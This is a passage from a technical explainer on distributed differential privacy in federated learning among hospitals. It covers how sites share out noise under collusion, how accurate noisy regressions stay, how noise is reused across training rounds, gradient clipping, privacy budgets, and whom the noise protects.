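The sites can avoid the noise of 206 if each adds only part of the noise and the cloud sees only the sum. Because the variances of independent noise add, each of $n$ sites draws noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$ and adds it before encrypting. With 50 sites, each adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4, and the total noise has a standard deviation of 29. *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for choosing training settings privately among a small group of institutions, uses this rule with an honest-but-curious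 server.

Each owner knows its own share of the noise, however, and can subtract it from the total. Owners who collude can subtract all of theirs. *SoK*, the survey of cryptographic training with differential privacy, therefore gives each owner a variance of at least $\sigma^2/(n-t)$, where $t$ is the number of colluding owners. For five hospitals, this gives:

| Colluding hospitals allowed for | Noise each hospital adds | Noise in the total |
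|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 29 |
| 1 | 15 | 33 |
| 2 | 17 | 38 |
| 3 | 21 | 46 |
| 4 | 29 | 65 |

Every hospital receives the result, so the hospitals need at least the row for one colluder if they want to protect their patients from each other.

The protection weakens gradually if more owners collude than planned. If the five hospitals plan for no collusion and four of them collude, only the fifth hospital's noise of 13 remains, and $\varepsilon$ for its patients rises from 1 to about 2.2. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues, 2020) made this gradual decline a design goal, so that one dishonest party cannot suddenly expose everyone else. It divides by $n-t-1$, which is slightly more cautious. Owners that drop out add no noise, so the hospitals should also subtract the number of dropouts they expect from the divisor.

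Planning for the worst case can greatly reduce accuracy in a large group. In the survey's experiments, with 100 clients per round and protection against 99 colluders, accuracy fell by up to 70 percentage points, to nearly the level of random guessing.

*Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that keeps owners from knowing their own noise. Every owner receives two encrypted noise values from every other owner, in an order that the server has shuffled, and adds one of the two. Colluders who sent the values know both but not which one the owner used. They could subtract the average of the two, but in a simulation with 5,000 owners this worked little better than subtracting nothing. The traffic grows with the number of pairs of owners and the number of weights, so the method suits noise that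 owners add once, at the end of training.

In the repaired regression scheme, each hospital must add noise to its parts of $G$ and $Q$ before computing the masked vector $Q + Gr$ from the noisy versions. Suppose the noise only changes the 4 in the two-feature example to 5. The masked vector becomes $(27, 9)$, the evaluator solves the system, and subtracting $r = (5,-3)$ gives the weights $(0.73, 2.18)$, which are correct for the noisy totals. If the hospitals had used the exact $G$ for the mask, the evaluator would have received $(22, 9)$ with the noisy matrix. The hospitals would then have ended up with $(-0.64, 3.09)$, because subtracting $r$ would not have removed all of the mask.

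### How accurate regressions remain

Hanada and colleagues tested noisy totals on their regressions with a separate baseline for each site. Each site sends its own tables, so each site adds the full noise. By their analysis, the squared error that the noise adds to the weights shrinks in proportion to the number of sites.

Hanada and colleagues simulated a six-variable model on 20 to 200 sites, four fifths of them with 2 to 10 patients and the rest with 50 to 100. They examined both the weights and their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each weight. The table shows the average reported standard error divided by the true spread of the weight over 10,000 runs, so 1 is ideal. The privacy settings they report are baseline values, which must be multiplied by $2p$, here 12, to give $\varepsilon$.

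| Sites | No noise | Baseline 16 ($\varepsilon = 192$) | Baseline 12 ($\varepsilon = 144$) | Baseline 8 ($\varepsilon = 96$) | Baseline 4 ($\varepsilon = 48$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 | 49 | 308 | 1,206 | 1,349 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 20 | 298 | 1,556 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 33 | 1,095 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 409 |

With 20 sites, none of these settings gave usable standard errors. A regression with one weight shows how such failures arise. If the sum of $x^2$ is 40 and the sum of $xy$ is 80, the weight is $80/40 = 2$. Noise that lowers the sum of $x^2$ to 2 raises the weight to 40, and a few such runs are enough to badly distort an average.

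On the Covid test data from the American children's hospital, with four variables and dozens of clinics, the method did much better. At a baseline of 4, or $\varepsilon = 32$, the weights typically moved by 0.008 in total and the standard errors grew by 8%. But at a baseline of 1, or $\varepsilon = 8$, the standard error typically doubled, and in one run out of ten the standard error was several hundred thousand times too large.

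Hanada and colleagues describe the protection at a baseline of 4 as meaningful, but the formal guarantee is very weak, since $e^{32}$ is about 80 trillion. They defend the setting with a reconstruction test, in which noise almost always stopped a solver from recovering the table of patients, even at a baseline of 8. However, their solver rounds each noisy entry to a whole number and only works if a table fits the results exactly. With three variables at a baseline of 8, the noise is only 0.39 per entry, but about one entry in five still rounds to the wrong number, which is enough to defeat the solver. An attacker who knew the other patients and wanted to know whether the last one had all three features or none would be wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts.

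Another problem is that the noise formula is proven only for $\varepsilon$ below 1. For three variables at a baseline of 16, the formula gives $\varepsilon = 96$ with $\delta = 0.01$, but a direct calculation gives a $\delta$ of about 0.9. In 2018, Borja Balle and Yu-Xiang Wang published an exact calculation that works for any $\varepsilon$, and hospitals should use that instead.

The bound of $2p$ also covers only the Gram matrix, but for these models each site sends a second table, of products of column totals. One more diabetic patient can raise a total from 50 to 51 and its square from 2,500 to 2,601. That is a change of 101, while the bound for six variables is 12. A site would need to add far more noise to that table to get even the stated guarantee.

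### Neural networks

Training a network reveals a new total in every round, and the noise has to limit what all of them reveal together. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) lists more than 70 studies of federated training with differential privacy. Those that use secure aggregation and protect a client's whole data set mostly have between 100 and 25 million clients, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 20. Studies with about ten owners usually protect single records.

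In Wei and colleagues' system, every client adds the full noise to its gradient and then splits the result among several servers. The encryption hides each update more thoroughly but does not reduce the noise.

The most useful recent progress comes from reusing noise across rounds. The server tracks the model as it changes, which amounts to tracking a running sum of all updates. With fresh noise in each round, the error in that sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and after 2,052 rounds it is about 45 times the noise of a single round. The error is smaller if later rounds cancel part of the earlier noise. A trusted server can do this easily because it draws all the noise itself.

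*DMM* (Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, 2024) does this without a trusted server. The clients change from round to round, so each group passes secret shares of the old noise to the next. In an experiment with 40 clients per round, a model trained to predict the next word in Stack Overflow posts was 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method in which clients add the noise, across the range of $\varepsilon$ tested. Its accuracy was close to that of methods with a trusted server. On handwritten characters, the gain was about 4 points. In the version of the word experiment that used less communication, with 64 clients, each client sent 25 megabytes per round, compared with 16 for ordinary secure aggregation. The most accurate version took 4.7 gigabytes. Five hospitals that take part in every round could each keep their own old noise without passing on any shares.

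Encrypted sums work on whole numbers, so the clients' noise must also be whole numbers. *SoK* favours Skellam noise, the difference between two random counts, because Skellam draws add up to another Skellam draw. But Bienstock and colleagues found in early experiments that it did much worse than noise from a whole-number version of the normal distribution.

Before adding noise, each owner has to *clip* every record's gradient, meaning that it shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit. Without a limit, one unusual patient could move the total by any amount, and no noise would be enough. The authors of the survey measured the time per batch on a network with about 90,000 weights:

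| Who trains | No differential privacy | Each party draws part of the noise | Servers draw the noise jointly under encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, while the server adds up encrypted updates | 0.19 s | 0.25 s | 3.1 s |
| Two servers, on secret shares | 6.5 s | 1,237 s | 1,239 s |

With differential privacy, servers that train on secret shares can no longer process a batch as a whole. They have to compute the length of each record's gradient separately, which takes square roots and comparisons on shared numbers. Hospitals that want both protections can first extract features on their own machines and have the servers train only a logistic regression. This made training about 100 times faster in one system that the survey covers.

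### Cohort, limits and budget

The noise determines the smallest cohort worth analysing. For noise of 29 to be at most 5% of an entry, the entry must be at least 580. That takes 5,800 patients if one in ten has diabetes, and 580,000 for a disease that affects one in a thousand. The five hospitals have 1,000 records between them and would learn that about 100 patients have diabetes, give or take 29. They would have to accept a larger $\varepsilon$, drop rare features or find more partners.

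Clipping limits matter for totals too. Ages in years would put values of up to 10,000 into the Gram matrix, so the hospitals should clip ages to an agreed range and scale them to lie between 0 and 1. They should choose the range from general knowledge, because the oldest age in the data is a fact about one patient. For neural networks, the limit takes some tuning. In one of the survey's experiments, a limit of 3 gave 82% accuracy and a limit of 1 gave 79%, while a limit of 10 added so much noise that the model was close to guessing.

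Every release about the same patients uses up part of a shared *privacy budget*. By the simplest rule, the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of all releases add up. To retrain ten times within a total of $\varepsilon = 1$, the hospitals would have to give each run $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the noise on $G$ would rise from 29 to 318. If the noise is normal, however, ten releases with the same noise reveal only as much as one release with that noise divided by $\sqrt{10}$, so $29 \cdot \sqrt{10}$, or about 92 per release, is enough.

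If the data grow over time, the hospitals can do better still by releasing one noisy total for each year's new patients and adding up the years themselves. Each patient then appears in only one release, so every release can use the whole budget. The noise in the running total is 29 in the first year and reaches 92 only in the tenth. Whatever plan they choose, the budget has to include abandoned runs and runs used only to choose settings.

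Networks can also use less privacy budget by training on random samples. If each record has a 1% chance of entering a batch, a step with $\varepsilon = 1$ has an effective $\varepsilon$ of only about 0.017 for that record. This holds only while nobody knows whose records were in the batch. In Heikkilä and colleagues' system, a hospital with no records in a batch still sends its noise so that its message looks like any other.

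### Protecting a record, a patient or a hospital

The definition protects whatever differs between $D$ and $D'$. If they differ in one row and a patient has five admissions, each in its own row, the guarantee for the patient weakens to $\varepsilon = 5$, and $\delta$ grows from 0.00001 to about 0.007. The hospitals can prevent this by combining each patient's rows into one or by clipping each patient's total contribution.

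*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a framework for banks and healthcare, protects whole institutions. This hides whether a particular hospital took part and what its patients have in common, but it requires many institutions. If five hospitals clip their updates to a length of 1, replacing one hospital's update can move the sum by 2, so $\varepsilon = 1$ requires noise of about 10 on every weight. The sum has a length of at most 5, so the noise on a single weight would be larger than the entire sum. A small federation can realistically protect only individual records or patients.

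### Whom the noise protects

If the cloud trains on encrypted data or solves a regression without decrypting the totals, it sees neither totals nor weights, so noise adds no protection against a cloud that acts alone. The noise protects patients from anyone who holds the finished model, including the other hospitals and readers of a published model. The cloud can hold it too, if a hospital leaks the weights or later rents a server from the same company to run the model. Noise also protects patients from people who see only the model's predictions, since those depend on the data only through the weights. It does not protect the hospitals' investment, because a stolen noisy model is still useful.

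Bienstock and colleagues point out that noise added by a server protects patients from the people who receive the model, but not from the server itself. The server sees the exact totals, and everyone else has to trust it to add the noise.

When only the finished weights are released, the owners may need very little noise. For logistic regression with a penalty of strength $\alpha$, Byrd and colleagues use the bound $2/(nk\alpha)$ for how far one record can move the average of $n$ locally trained models, where $k$ is the size of the smallest data set and no record's gradient is longer than 1. With five hospitals, at least 100 records each and $\alpha = 0.1$, one patient can move the weights by at most 0.04. Noise of a similar size would hide the patient's influence and barely affect weights of around 1.

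Noise also gives some protection if the encryption fails. Two colluding servers would see each hospital's upload with only that hospital's share of the noise, which is 13 instead of 29 in the five-hospital example. Hospitals worried about this can each add the full 29, which raises the noise in the total to 65. Hospitals that trust one another and keep the weights to themselves can reasonably leave the noise out, if they reconsider before they publish, sell or share the model.
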